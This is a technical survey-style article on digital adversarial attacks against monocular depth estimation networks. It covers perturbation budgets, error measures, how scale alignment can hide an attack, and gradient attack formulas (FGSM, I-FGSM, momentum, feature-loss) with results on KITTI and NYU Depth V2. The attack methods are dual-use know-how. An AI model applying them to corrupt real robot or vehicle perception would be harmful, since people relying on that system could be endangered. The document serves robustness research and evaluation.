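# Digital adversarial attacks on monocular depth estimation

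## How a network estimates depth from one image, and what a digital attack changes

Monocular depth estimation uses a single image to predict the distance from the camera to every visible surface. Today a neural network makes this prediction and outputs a depth map, a grid the size of the image that holds one predicted distance per pixel. Engineers use the technique in robotics, autonomous driving and augmented reality, partly because one camera is cheaper and simpler than a stereo pair or a laser scanner. A digital adversarial attack changes the pixel values of the network's input by small, computed amounts to make the depth map wrong. The changes can be too faint for a person to notice.

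### Why one image does not determine depth

An object of height H at distance Z makes an image of height h = fH/Z, where f is the camera's focal length. Doubling both H and Z leaves h unchanged, so a small near object and a large far one can fill the same pixels. The focal length is also unknown. In their survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) rendered one room through several virtual cameras. Two cameras with different fields of view and positions gave similar pictures although the true distances differed.

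Better networks have not removed the ambiguity. In *One Scene, Two Depths*, Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran current models on 3,161 photographs of scenes with glass, where the glass and the objects behind it lie on the same line of sight, so either distance is correct. The models differed in whether they tended to estimate the distance to the glass or to the objects behind it. For some models, using an edge-filtered version of the same photograph switched the answer without any change to the network's weights.

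### The cues a network learns

A network has to fill this gap with regularities from its training images. Human vision relies on similar regularities, known as pictorial cues, and van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, listed eight: position in the image, overlap, texture density, converging lines, apparent size, shading, blur and haze. For cars on a road they expected only two to matter. One is apparent size: a network that has learned how tall cars are can solve the formula above for Z. The other is vertical position. On flat ground, the nearer an object stands, the lower its base sits in the picture, and

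Z = fY / (y − y_h)

where Y is the camera's height above the road, y the image row at which the object touches the ground, and y_h the row of the horizon. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a camera 1.6 metres up, tyres that meet the road 56 pixels below the horizon put a car at 20 metres. At 28 pixels the car is at 40 metres.

To separate the cues of size and position, van Dijk and de Croon cut cars out of driving photographs and pasted them into other street scenes, at simulated distances of one to three times the original. They made three sets of images, changing both size and position, only position, or only size. They tested four convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters over the image, on each set. The networks still estimated roughly the right distance when only position changed, but none of their estimates changed when only size did. For example, they estimated the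 same distance for a car shrunk to a third of its original size with its tyres on the same row of the image. The four networks had different designs and training methods, so the result is probably not specific to one of them.

An object's vertical position in the image gives its distance only if the camera's tilt is known. When van Dijk and de Croon cropped the images higher or lower to imitate a tilt of two or three degrees, the depth maps reflected only part of the shift, and the estimated distances to obstacles changed.

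Their preprint from May of that year covers only Monodepth, a 2017 network often used in work on attacks. Van Dijk and de Croon found that a car's bottom and side edges were enough for the network to produce an almost complete car in the depth map. A fridge and a dog pasted onto the road blended into the road surface in the depth map until a dark shadow was added under them. Colour mattered little, as switching to greyscale images raised the average relative error only from 0.124 to 0.130. Painting every object in the flat average colour of its class raised it to 0.244.

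These results cover one kind of scene and one generation of networks. A 2023 follow-up, *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, repeated the tests on DPT, which uses the newer transformer design. DPT relied less on where an object touches the ground and also used the object's size. It detected the fridge even without a shadow. These differences may be due to DPT's larger and more varied training set rather than its design. *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 pretrained vision models and found human-like depth cues in the more recent, larger ones. Those cues can still mislead. In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025), current depth models consistently failed on images designed as 3D illusions.

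Context is another cue. Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, turned street photographs upside down and found that Monodepth2, the successor to Monodepth, still predicted that the bottom half was near and the top half far, even though the bottom was now sky. They could also erase part of a person from the depth map by changing only pixels outside that person, so the predicted depth at one point depends on other parts of the image.

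It is less clear whether these cues explain why attacks succeed. Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, argued that dependence on features other than depth makes these networks vulnerable. This is plausible, but the cue experiments do not establish it, because they used visible changes, such as a pasted fridge or a missing edge, while adversarial changes are usually invisible. Hu and Okatani (2019), in *Analysis of Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation Through Adversarial Attacks*, conjectured nearly the opposite, that attacks work mostly through pixels that carry little depth information but that the network still processes.

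### From image to depth map

Most depth networks have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the image into internal features, which are arrays of numbers at progressively lower resolution. The decoder expands these into a full-size depth map, often using shortcut connections that carry fine detail from the encoder. In a convolutional encoder, each filter covers a small neighbourhood, so distant parts of the image influence one another only after many layers. A transformer encoder cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. DPT joined a transformer encoder to a convolutional decoder, and Liu and colleagues report that this lowered relative error by up to 28 per cent compared with convolutional networks.

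Many networks output disparity instead of depth. The term comes from stereo vision, where it means the number of pixels by which a point shifts between the left and right pictures:

disparity = baseline × focal length / depth

The baseline is the distance between the two cameras. With a baseline of half a metre and a focal length of 700 pixels, a surface at 10 metres has a disparity of 35 pixels and one at 50 metres has 7. If an attack lowers both disparities by one pixel, the estimated distance increases by about 30 centimetres for the near surface and by more than 8 metres for the far one. An attack that causes a small error in disparity can therefore cause a large error in metres.

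Depth maps can be metric or relative. Metric depth is in real units. Relative depth is correct only up to an unknown scale, and often an unknown shift too. When both are unknown, if D is a valid map, so is αD + β for any positive α and any β. Among recent models, the first two versions of Depth Anything mainly give relative depth, as *Depth Anything with Any Prior* (2025) notes, whereas Metric3D and Depth Pro give metric depth. This distinction affects which attacks make sense. A perturbation that makes the whole scene appear 10 per cent closer is a serious fault in a metric map but leaves a relative map valid.

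Networks also differ in how they learn. Supervised training compares each prediction with depth measured by a device such as a laser scanner or depth camera, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. Self-supervised training needs no measured depth. Monodepth learned from stereo pairs. The network predicts disparity from one picture, a warping step uses that disparity to rebuild one view from the other, and training reduces the difference between the rebuilt view and the real one. SfMLearner, also from 2017, does this with neighbouring video frames, using a second network to estimate how the camera moved between them. Wong and colleagues point out that stereo training can give metric depth because the distance between the cameras is known, while video training leaves the scale unknown. In use, all of these networks receive a single image.

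### Datasets and model families

Most early work on attacks uses two datasets, KITTI and NYU Depth V2. KITTI contains street scenes recorded by stereo cameras and a laser scanner mounted on a car, in images of about 1242 × 375 pixels. The laser measures depth at roughly 5 per cent of the pixels in an image. Researchers usually follow the "Eigen split", which sets aside 697 images for testing. NYU Depth V2 covers 464 indoor scenes, mostly homes and offices, recorded with a Kinect depth camera at 640 × 480 pixels. Its usual test set has 654 images. Early networks trained on one of these datasets failed on the other, so a result on KITTI is weak evidence about indoor scenes.

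| Network | Year | Encoder | Training signal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen and colleagues' network | 2014 | Convolutional | Measured depth | Metric depth |
| Monodepth | 2017 | Convolutional | Stereo pairs | Disparity |
| SfMLearner | 2017 | Convolutional | Video | Disparity, unknown scale |
| Monodepth2 | 2019 | Convolutional | Stereo pairs or video | Disparity |
| DPT | 2021 | Transformer | Depth labels from many datasets | Relative disparity |
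| Depth Anything V1 and V2 | 2024 | Transformer | Labelled images, plus millions labelled by other networks | Relative disparity |
| MoGe-2 | 2025 | Transformer | Real and synthetic depth | Metric depth |

Depth Anything 3 followed in late 2025. Diffusion models such as Marigold start from random noise and refine it into a depth map step by step. Liu and colleagues compared more than twenty recent models on ten datasets, but they used only unaltered images, so their ranking doesn't measure how well the models withstand an attack. Most attack results from 2018 to 2020 are for the convolutional networks in the upper half of the table.

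### What the attacker changes

A digital attacker edits the image's pixel values after the camera records them and before the network receives them. The scene, the lens and the network's weights stay unchanged. The attacker needs write access to the image, for instance through compromised camera software or an uploaded file. In a physical attack, the attacker instead changes the scene or the optics, so the camera itself records the altered image.

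The attack adds a perturbation δ, an array with the same shape as the image x, so the network receives x + δ. No entry of δ may exceed a budget ε in absolute value. Papers state ε on different scales, so their budgets can be compared only after conversion to the same scale. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018) allowed a change of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale of ordinary image files. Other papers state the budget for pixel values between 0 and 1. The largest budget in Wong and colleagues' experiments was 0.02, or about 5 on the 0 to 255 scale.

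An attacker uses a gradient to find a good δ. Let L be a loss, a single number for how far the predicted depth map lies from some reference map. The gradient of L with respect to the input has one entry g_i for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which L rises as that value rises. Training uses the same calculation with respect to the weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixel values. For a small perturbation, the loss changes by about the sum of the products g_i δ_i, and the largest such change under a budget ε is ε times the sum of the absolute values |g_i|. In Wong and colleagues' tests, Monodepth2 took colour images of 640 × 192 pixels, each with 368,640 separate values, so many tiny changes in the right direction can add up to a large effect.

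With white-box access, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute this gradient. With black-box access, the attacker has neither, and must either query the network or compute the perturbation on a different network and hope that it also works on the target. Definitions of black-box differ slightly. In the survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) call an attack black-box if the target's parameters and architecture are unknown. Mopuri and colleagues add that the attacker should also lack a large training dataset. An attack that is black-box by the first definition may therefore still have used such a dataset.

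Attacks also differ in their aim. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, wrote the options down as optimisation problems. Here f is the network and y the true depth map:

- An untargeted attack makes L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible. Any error will do.
- A targeted attack makes L(f(x + δ), t) as small as possible, where t is a depth map of the attacker's choosing. For Zhang and colleagues, t is the true map with one object moved to a set distance, 100 metres in their experiments. Wong and colleagues allow any map, including that of a different street.
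- A universal attack looks for one δ that makes the average loss over many training images large. The attacker then adds it, unchanged, to new images.

Zhang and colleagues list the universal attack as a third type, but "universal" describes a separate property, how many images one perturbation has to work on. A universal perturbation can also have a target. Mopuri and colleagues describe earlier work that used targeted universal perturbations against semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel with a category.

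### Early work

Mopuri and colleagues published universal perturbations for depth in 2018 and tested them on Monodepth and KITTI. They described their algorithm as the first of its kind for convolutional networks that predict quantities instead of categories. In November 2019 Hu and Okatani attacked indoor images from NYU Depth V2 one at a time and wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported this vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues published a taxonomy and a broad set of experiments on KITTI in March 2020. They too wrote that they knew of no existing attacks on tasks such as depth estimation, although their own review of related work discusses both earlier papers. Later in 2020, Wong and colleagues credited the universal work and presented the targeted case as their contribution, but they do not cite Zhang and colleagues, who had already targeted single objects. In September 2020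 Yamanaka and colleagues claimed the first attack in real scenes. Several of these claims to be first contradict each other unless each is limited to its own setting, which for Wong and colleagues is replacing or rescaling the whole predicted scene.

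## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

The early papers test attacks in different ways. Zhang and colleagues measured how far an attacked depth map lay from laser measurements. Wong and colleagues measured how far it lay from the attack's target map, and Mopuri and colleagues also measured how far it had moved from the network's prediction on the clean image. The papers also allowed different amounts of change to the pixels. Depending on these choices, an attack that leaves the depth map "7 per cent away" may be strong or may have done very little. A tester therefore has to fix the limit on pixel changes, the reference depth, the error measure and the controls before computing any perturbation.

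### The budget

A tester needs the range of a paper's pixel values to put budgets on one scale, but not every paper states it. Zhang and colleagues give a budget of 16 with no range. Their scale must be 0 to 255, because their attack changes each value by 1 per step, which would turn black into white on a scale from 0 to 1. Wong and colleagues also used three budgets below their largest, down to 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. Many recent tests use 8, as in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025). Some use smaller budgets, such as the 3 in *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026).

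| Source | Budget as stated | Budget on the 0 to 255 scale | Steps per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Mopuri and colleagues | 10 | 10 | Until the effect stops growing |
| *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* | 8/255 | 8 | 10 |
| Wong and colleagues | 0.002 to 0.02 | 0.5 to 5.1 | 500 |
| Belousov and colleagues | 3/255 | 3 | 50 |

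The last column matters because an attack with few steps may not find the most damaging perturbation within its budget. Wong and colleagues tried between 200 and 1,000 steps and gained little beyond 500. A failed 10-step attack is therefore weak evidence that the network can withstand perturbations within that budget.

The conversion can go wrong when a network rescales pixel values before its first layer, as many do. The indoor network that Wong and colleagues attacked divides by the standard deviation of its dataset, which multiplies the image and the perturbation by about 5, so a budget of 0.02 becomes roughly 0.1 at the first layer. A tester who applied 0.02 after this step would allow a change of only about 1 on the 0 to 255 scale.

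The smallest budget in Wong and colleagues' experiments is half of one brightness level, but ordinary image files store brightness as whole numbers. Saving the attacked image that way would either erase each change or round it up to a full level. Results at that budget therefore apply only to an attacker who can edit the numbers inside the running program.

Researchers usually justify a budget by calling the change invisible. Wong and colleagues tested this by showing 28 people 40 pairs of images and asking whether the images in each pair were the same. In 20 of the pairs, one image carried a perturbation at the largest budget, 0.02 (about 5 on a 0–255 pixel scale), computed either to rescale the predicted scene by 10 per cent or to flip it. On average, people noticed one of the 20. This is decent evidence that perturbations within that budget are invisible, but Wong and colleagues do not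 report how often people called identical images different, so the one detection may have been a guess.

The study doesn't cover budgets of 8, 10 or 16. Mopuri and colleagues offered example pictures for those sizes, as did Zhang and colleagues. Invisibility may also matter less than this suggests, since nobody looks at most of the frames a robot's camera sends to its network.

### True depth or the clean prediction

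A tester can compare the attacked depth map with the true depth or with the network's prediction on the unaltered image. Suppose a wall stands at 10 metres and the network estimates 12. If an attack moves the estimate to 14, the prediction changes by 17 per cent and the error doubles. If the attack moves it to 10, the prediction changes by the same percentage but the error disappears.

Safety depends on true depth, but sensors measure it at only some pixels. The KITTI images that Zhang and colleagues used have laser depth at about 30 per cent of pixels, even after merging several scans, so an attack's effect on the other 70 per cent isn't counted. Their four networks were also wrong by 4.2 to 4.7 metres before any attack, so the error under attack is hard to interpret without the clean error. Attacked predictions can instead be compared with clean ones, which cover every pixel and need no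 depth sensor. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (2025) includes a comparison of this kind, called self-consistency.

The choice between the true depth and the clean prediction as the reference affects the attack as well as the score. *Test-Time Defense* used a loss against the true depth, which few real attackers would know. Maximising the distance from the clean prediction requires only the network, but the attack has to start from a little random noise because at the clean image the distance is zero and there is no gradient to follow.

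### Error measures

*Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation* (Wu, Nugent and colleagues, 2025) points out that two depth papers can each report five to seven measures and share none. Attack papers mostly use the four below, where p is the predicted depth at a pixel and d is the reference depth.

- **Root mean squared error (RMSE)** is √(mean of (p − d)²), in metres. Squaring gives the largest errors most of the weight.
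- **Absolute relative error** is the mean of |p − d| / d, so a 1-metre error counts for more on a near surface than on a far one.
- **The share within 1.25** is the share of pixels for which the larger of p/d and d/p is below 1.25. Papers write it δ₁ or δ < 1.25, which has nothing to do with the perturbation δ.
- **Masked mean depth** is the mean of p over the pixels of a chosen object.

Relative error and the share within 1.25 remain in use for the newest networks, for instance in *OpenDepth* (2026).

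Which of two attacks is stronger can depend on which of these measures is used. For example, ten pixels might all lie at 10 metres. Attack A moves all ten to 13 metres, while attack B moves one to 60 metres and leaves the other nine unchanged.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 3 m | 15.8 m |
| Absolute relative error | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Share within 1.25 | 0% | 90% |

B is the stronger attack by RMSE and relative error, but A is far stronger by the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25. Which is worse in practice depends on how the depth map is used. If the ten pixels cover a parked car and the software takes their median, it gets 13 metres under A and the correct 10 under B. If the one pixel whose depth B changes covers a thin pole, the pole disappears from the depth map. Mopuri and colleagues found the same reversal with two of their own perturbations.

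Relative error also penalises overestimates of depth more heavily than underestimates. If an attack changes a surface's estimated depth from 10 metres to 40, the relative error is 3, but if it changes the estimate from 40 metres to 10, the error is only 0.75. No underestimate can score above 1. An attack that creates false nearby obstacles, which might make a car brake unnecessarily, will therefore look mild by this measure. The share within 1.25 treats both directions alike.

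Zhang and colleagues measured their targeted attacks by masked mean depth, the average predicted depth inside an object's mask. They chose cars, people and riders within 50 metres, whose predicted depth averaged about 21 metres before the attack, and tried to raise it to 100. A result of 60 metres could mean that the whole object now appears at 60, or that half of it appears at 100 and half still appears at 20. A tester also needs to measure the error outside the mask, because masked mean depth excludes it and an attack that corrupted the whole depth map could score as well as one that moved a single car.

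Mopuri and colleagues wanted one definition of "fooling" for several tasks and proposed the generalized fooling rate. If M is a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to a best score of R, then

GFR(M) = (R − M(attacked prediction, clean prediction)) / R

If M is the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 and R = 1, the fooling rate is the share of pixels whose predicted depth the attack changed by a factor of 1.25 or more. The rate does not use true depth, so a poor network that is hard to disturb gets a low rate, as Mopuri and colleagues intended. The formula works only for measures where higher is better. If M were an error measure, an attack that changed nothing would give M = 0 and a fooling rate of 100 per cent.

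None of the common measures changes much when a smooth surface is made bumpy, although people notice the difference easily. Wu and colleagues found this by distorting the true depth maps of 95 synthetic scenes in controlled ways and comparing each measure's sensitivity to the distortions with people's. An attack that put ripples into a flat road might therefore get a very low score.

### Distance from a target

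For targeted attacks, Wong and colleagues computed relative error against the target map instead of the true depth, so a lower error means a better attack. This error should be compared with that of an attack that has no effect, which is |α| / (1 + α) when the target is (1 + α) times the clean prediction. For example, if the target is 10 per cent farther away, a surface predicted at 10 metres has a target of 11 metres, and leaving the prediction unchanged gives an error of 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If the target is 10 per cent closer, the error is 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

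Wong and colleagues retrained Monodepth2 on attacked images and then found that perturbations with a budget of 0.002 brought its prediction to about 7 per cent from a target 10 per cent closer or farther. If the error is even across the scene, a surface at 10 metres moved only to about 10.2 metres when the target was 11, or to about 9.6 when the target was 9. Their conclusion that the retrained network was still not immune is fair, but the attack was weak at this budget.

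A clearer number is the part of the gap that the attack closed:

1 − (error with the attack / error without it)

In this example it is 23 per cent for the farther target and 37 per cent for the closer one. The same formula works for targets where the error without an attack varies from image to image. For instance, many streets look similar on the left and right, so the clean prediction may already be close to its mirror image, and a low error against a mirrored target would be weak evidence that the attack succeeded.

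### How alignment can hide an attack

Networks that predict relative depth leave the scale and shift open, so evaluators usually fit both before scoring. *OpenDepth* does this in disparity. With p_i now standing for the network's raw output at pixel i and d_i for the true depth, the fit chooses a and b to minimise

Σ (a·p_i + b − 1/d_i)²

and the aligned depth is 1 / (a·p_i + b). Suppose an attack makes the whole scene look 30 per cent farther away by dividing every disparity by 1.3. If b was zero or not, the fit simply returns 1.3a in place of a, and the aligned map is the same as before the attack. The attack has added no error at all. The same is true of any attack that turns p into s·p + t, as long as s is not zero. The formula doesn't even require a to be positive, so an attack that swapped near and far by replacing each p with a constant minus p would go unnoticed too.

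A large local error causes the opposite problem, because it can shift the fit away from pixels that the attack never touched. Attacks A and B from the ten-pixel example show both effects when a least-squares fit adjusts only the scale of the depth values. The best factor for A is 10/13, which returns every pixel to 10 metres. For B, the single outlier lowers the factor to 1/3, so the nine correct pixels move to 3.3 metres and the outlier to 20.

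| Measure | A, unaligned | A, aligned | B, unaligned | B, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 3 m | 0 m | 15.8 m | 7.1 m |
| Absolute relative error | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Share within 1.25 | 0% | 100% | 90% | 0% |

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *BenchDepth*, ran a larger version of this test. They used a random grid of 500 × 500 depths as both truth and prediction, then concentrated roughly the same total error in a smaller and smaller corner. Without alignment, the share of predicted depths within a factor of 1.25 of the truth rose as the corner shrank, as it should, but alignment changed the trend entirely. A fitting method that discards outliers reduced the problem but did not remove it.

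The score also depends on which pixels are used to fit the alignment. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* fits the alignment on the same pixels that it scores, which may be a single object. If that object is a car, an attack that multiplied all of its predicted depths by four, from 20 metres to 80, would not change its score.

Whether this is a fault depends on how the system uses the depth map. If its software rescales every frame using a known distance, an attack that only rescales the scene does no harm, and the aligned score is the right one. If the software sets the scale once and keeps it, the same attack is serious, and the tester should fit a and b on the clean prediction and keep them fixed for the attacked one. Networks that predict metric depth should not need alignment, but Li and colleagues note that some evaluations align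 their output anyway.

### Controls

Almost any change to an image shifts the depth map a little, so a tester has to separate the effect of the computed pattern from that of ordinary noise. Mopuri and colleagues did this by testing random noise with values between −10 and 10. It barely affected one version of Monodepth, raising the relative error from 0.133 to 0.134 and the RMSE from 5.55 to 5.58 metres.

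The control using uniform random noise is slightly too weak, because its values average only half the limit in magnitude, while computed perturbations tend to push many values to the limit. A stricter control would set every value to the limit with a random sign, or shuffle the attack's own values among the pixels.

Another useful baseline is a prediction that ignores the image and always returns the mean depth of the training set. On KITTI, this gives a relative error of 0.361, an RMSE of 8.1 metres and 64 per cent of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. If an attack makes a network less accurate than this, using the mean would be better than using the network. The choice of measure also matters here, because a network can be worse than the baseline on one measure and better on another. One of Mopuri and colleagues' perturbations raised Monodepth's relative error to 0.380, which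 is worse than the baseline, but left 71 per cent of pixels within a factor of 1.25, which is better.

The remaining control is to compare an attack with ordinary image changes. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine such changes, including JPEG compression, blur, fog, frost and contrast changes, to NYU Depth V2 at five strengths each. They tested the largest version of DINOv2, a transformer encoder from Meta, with a small added part that predicts depth. Its RMSE on clean images was 0.35 metres. Frost raised this the most, by 0.12 metres, while contrast changes had no measurable effect. Gaussian noise raised it by only 0.02 metres, although the noise had a standard deviation of 5 to 26 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is more than most attack budgets.

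Belousov and colleagues' attack on a smaller DINOv2, with a budget of 3, raised the RMSE on the same dataset from 0.55 to 6.41 metres. The two studies are only loosely comparable because their networks differ, but Belousov and colleagues also tested their own network on clean images altered without an attack. The RMSE was 0.57 metres with JPEG compression and 0.68 with blur. The most damaging alteration, reducing the image to dithered greyscale, raised it to only 1.85.

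## Raising the depth error on a single image

The simplest attack on a depth network is an untargeted attack on one image. The attacker wants the perturbation δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

No formula gives the best δ, because f is a network with millions of weights, but an attacker with white-box access can approximate this δ by following the gradient. Zhang and colleagues attacked depth networks with three gradient methods that others had developed against image classifiers, using the L2 distance between predicted and measured depth as the loss.

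### The gradient sign methods

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and sign replaces each entry with +1 or −1. Every pixel value therefore moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

The iterated form, I-FGSM, starts at x_0 = x and repeats a smaller step:

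x_{t+1} = Clip(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)))

The step size is α. Clip keeps each pixel value within ε of the original, and most programs also keep values within the valid range of 0 to 255. The attack recomputes the gradient at each step, so later steps can correct earlier ones. Many papers call this method projected gradient descent (PGD).

The number of steps times the step size α must be at least the budget ε, or the attack cannot use its whole budget. Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 16 and 20 steps of 1, so a pixel value that moves the wrong way for the first three steps can no longer reach the opposite limit. Belousov and colleagues used a budget of 3 and 50 steps of 0.24, enough to cross from one limit to the other twice. Hu and Okatani used a step larger than the budget, so each step sent every pixel value straight to one of its two limits.

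The third method, MI-FGSM, adds momentum. It keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps in the direction of that sum:

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇L(x_t) / ‖∇L(x_t)‖₁

x_{t+1} = Clip(x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1}))

The running sum starts at zero. Each new gradient is divided by the sum of its absolute values so that a single large gradient doesn't dominate. The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. With μ = 1, which Zhang and colleagues chose, they count as much as the newest one. The method reduces to I-FGSM when μ = 0, so Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) write the two as a single algorithm in *Beyond Classification*. Momentum is meant to steady the direction and carry the attack past poor local maxima.

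### Why direction matters more than size

A toy model illustrates how tiny changes add up. Suppose the predicted depth at one point is a weighted sum of 368,640 pixel values, the number Monodepth2 takes as input. Each weight has a magnitude of 0.00001 metres per brightness level, and some are positive and others negative. Changing one value by 5 levels then moves the prediction by 0.05 millimetres.

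If the attacker changes every value by 5 and matches each sign to the sign of its weight, all the contributions add:

368,640 × 0.00001 × 5 ≈ 18.4 metres

If the signs are random, most contributions cancel. The typical size of what remains grows with the square root of the number of values, which is about 607:

607 × 0.00001 × 5 ≈ 0.03 metres

The two perturbations change every pixel value by the same amount, but one has about 600 times the effect of the other. This is probably much of the reason random noise of up to 10 levels barely affected Monodepth in the tests by Mopuri and colleagues.

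The attacker's advantage over noise is largest when all the weights are equal, which they are not in a real network. If only 1 per cent of the values influenced the point, the advantage would fall from about 600 to about 60. A depth map also has many thousands of points that all depend on the same perturbation. A change that raises the depth at one point may lower it at another, so the gradient of the loss is a compromise among them.

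The gradient also changes as the image changes. In a linear model, doubling the budget would double the added error, but when Hu and Okatani doubled the budget of a one-step attack on an indoor network, the increase in RMSE went only from 0.50 to 0.58 metres. Further steps also raise the error a great deal on real networks, whereas in a linear model the first step would already be the best possible.

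### White-box results on KITTI

Zhang and colleagues trained four networks with the same decoder design but different convolutional encoders, and attacked each on the 6,852 images of a KITTI validation set. The encoders were VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet, which are standard image-recognition designs. The number in each encoder's name is its number of layers. The table gives the RMSE in metres.

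| Encoder | Clean | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.17 | 11.58 | 42.27 | 38.37 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.22 | 11.54 | 35.05 | 32.37 |
| VGG-16 | 4.42 | 11.50 | 37.40 | 36.23 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.70 | 12.54 | 25.25 | 24.52 |

One step of FGSM raised the error of all four networks above 8.1 metres, the error on KITTI from always predicting the mean training depth, though that figure comes from different test images. Twenty steps produced twice the one-step error for ResNet-101 and more than three times for the others. Testing with FGSM alone would have badly underestimated the danger and ranked the networks wrongly, since ResNet-101 had the highest error after one step and the lowest after twenty.

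Momentum did slightly worse than plain iteration on every network. It usually helped only when Zhang and colleagues applied a perturbation computed for one network to another.

An RMSE of 42 metres means the depth map was badly wrong on average, but without the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25, we can't tell how much of each image was wrong.

Zhang and colleagues found that ResNet-50 was both the most accurate network on clean images and the most vulnerable to attack, which they considered consistent with an earlier claim that more accurate models are more vulnerable. Their four data points give this claim weak support at best. Under I-FGSM, the most accurate network was affected most and the least accurate was affected least, but the middle two were in the wrong order. A random ordering of four networks would fit the claim at least this well one time in six. The clean errors of ResNet-50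 and ResNet-18 also differ by only 5 centimetres, while their attacked errors differ by more than 7 metres, so something other than accuracy must explain the gap. Under FGSM, contrary to the claim, the least accurate network had the largest error.

### Corrupting features instead of the output

All three methods compute their loss on the finished depth map. Mathew, Patra and Mathew (2020), in *Monocular Depth Estimators*, argued that this is a weak way to attack depth networks, because the hidden layers still hold much of the information about the scene. They proposed a loss that acts on the hidden layers directly, which they call deep feature annihilation. For each layer l, the loss multiplies the activations for the clean image by those for the attacked image, entry by entry, and measures how much the products vary:

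F_l = F_l(attacked) × F_l(clean)

L = Σ_l W_l · log(1 + mean(F_l²) − mean(F_l)²)

W_l is the weight for layer l, set by trial and error. The sum covers every convolutional layer except the first few, and the attacker minimizes L.

Suppose a layer has just two activations, 1 and 9 on the clean image. With no attack, the products are 1 and 81, and their variance is 1,600. If the attack flattens the activations to 5 and 5, the products are 5 and 45 and the variance drops to 400. If it swaps them, both products are 9 and the variance is zero. The loss therefore favours inverting the pattern over flattening it. Mathew and colleagues saw such an inversion when they plotted the features of an attacked network, with strong activations weakened and weak ones exaggerated. They also tried reducing the variance of the attacked features alone, which worked less well.

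One attack trains a second network on more than 45,000 KITTI frames to generate a perturbation for any image, instead of optimising each perturbation separately. Training is slow, but each new image then needs only one pass through that network and no gradient from the target depth network. The tests covered six self-supervised depth networks, including SfMLearner, Monodepth and Monodepth2.

At a budget of 0.05, or about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the feature loss raised the RMSE by 70 to 171 per cent, while FGSM raised it by 7 to 26 per cent. Monodepth2's error rose from 4.9 metres to 13.3 with the feature loss and to 6.2 with FGSM. At a budget of 0.01, the feature loss lost its advantage on some networks. Monodepth2's error was 5.0 metres with the feature loss and 5.5 with FGSM, and the feature loss had no effect on Monodepth.

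These numbers don't show that features are a better target than the output, because FGSM attacks the output but also takes only one step. Zhang and colleagues had already found that taking more steps on an output loss can triple the error. The comparison still needs an iterated attack on the output of the same six networks.

In one test on transformers, attacking the depth output raised the error more than attacking attention or internal features. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attacked depth networks built on DINOv2 with a budget of 8. One of their losses targets attention, the weights that set how much each image patch draws on every other patch, and pushes weight away from the patches that mattered most on the clean image. Another moves the encoder's output features as far as possible from their clean values.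 For the smallest DINOv2, the attention loss raised the RMSE on NYU Depth V2 from 0.49 metres to 1.50 and the feature loss raised it to 1.44, while PGD on the depth output raised it to 2.60. Silva and colleagues designed their losses to work without knowing the task, so the smaller increases don't mean the losses failed at their purpose. But an attacker who cares only about depth and can compute gradients through the whole network should probably start with the output.

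Among the six networks that Mathew and colleagues attacked, accuracy on clean images was almost unrelated to error under attack. Monodepth2 was the most accurate on clean images and DDVO, a network trained on video, was the second least accurate, yet at a budget of 0.05 both had errors above 13 metres, much higher than the other four.

### Which pixels the attack works through

To find out which parts of an image an attack uses, Hu and Okatani attacked a depth network with a ResNet-50 encoder on the usual 654 test images of NYU Depth V2. The network's RMSE on clean images was 0.555 metres. Ten steps of I-FGSM raised it to 1.47 metres at a budget of 0.05 and 1.79 metres at 0.1. At the smaller budget, the share of pixels with a predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth fell from 84 to 25 per cent. The choice of loss made little difference. Five losses, including absolute, squared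 and relative error, gave RMSEs between 1.69 and 1.84 metres after five steps at a budget of 0.1.

The size of these budgets is uncertain. A budget of 0.05 is about 13 brightness levels if it applies to pixel values between 0 and 1, but only about 3 if it applies after the usual rescaling of the input.

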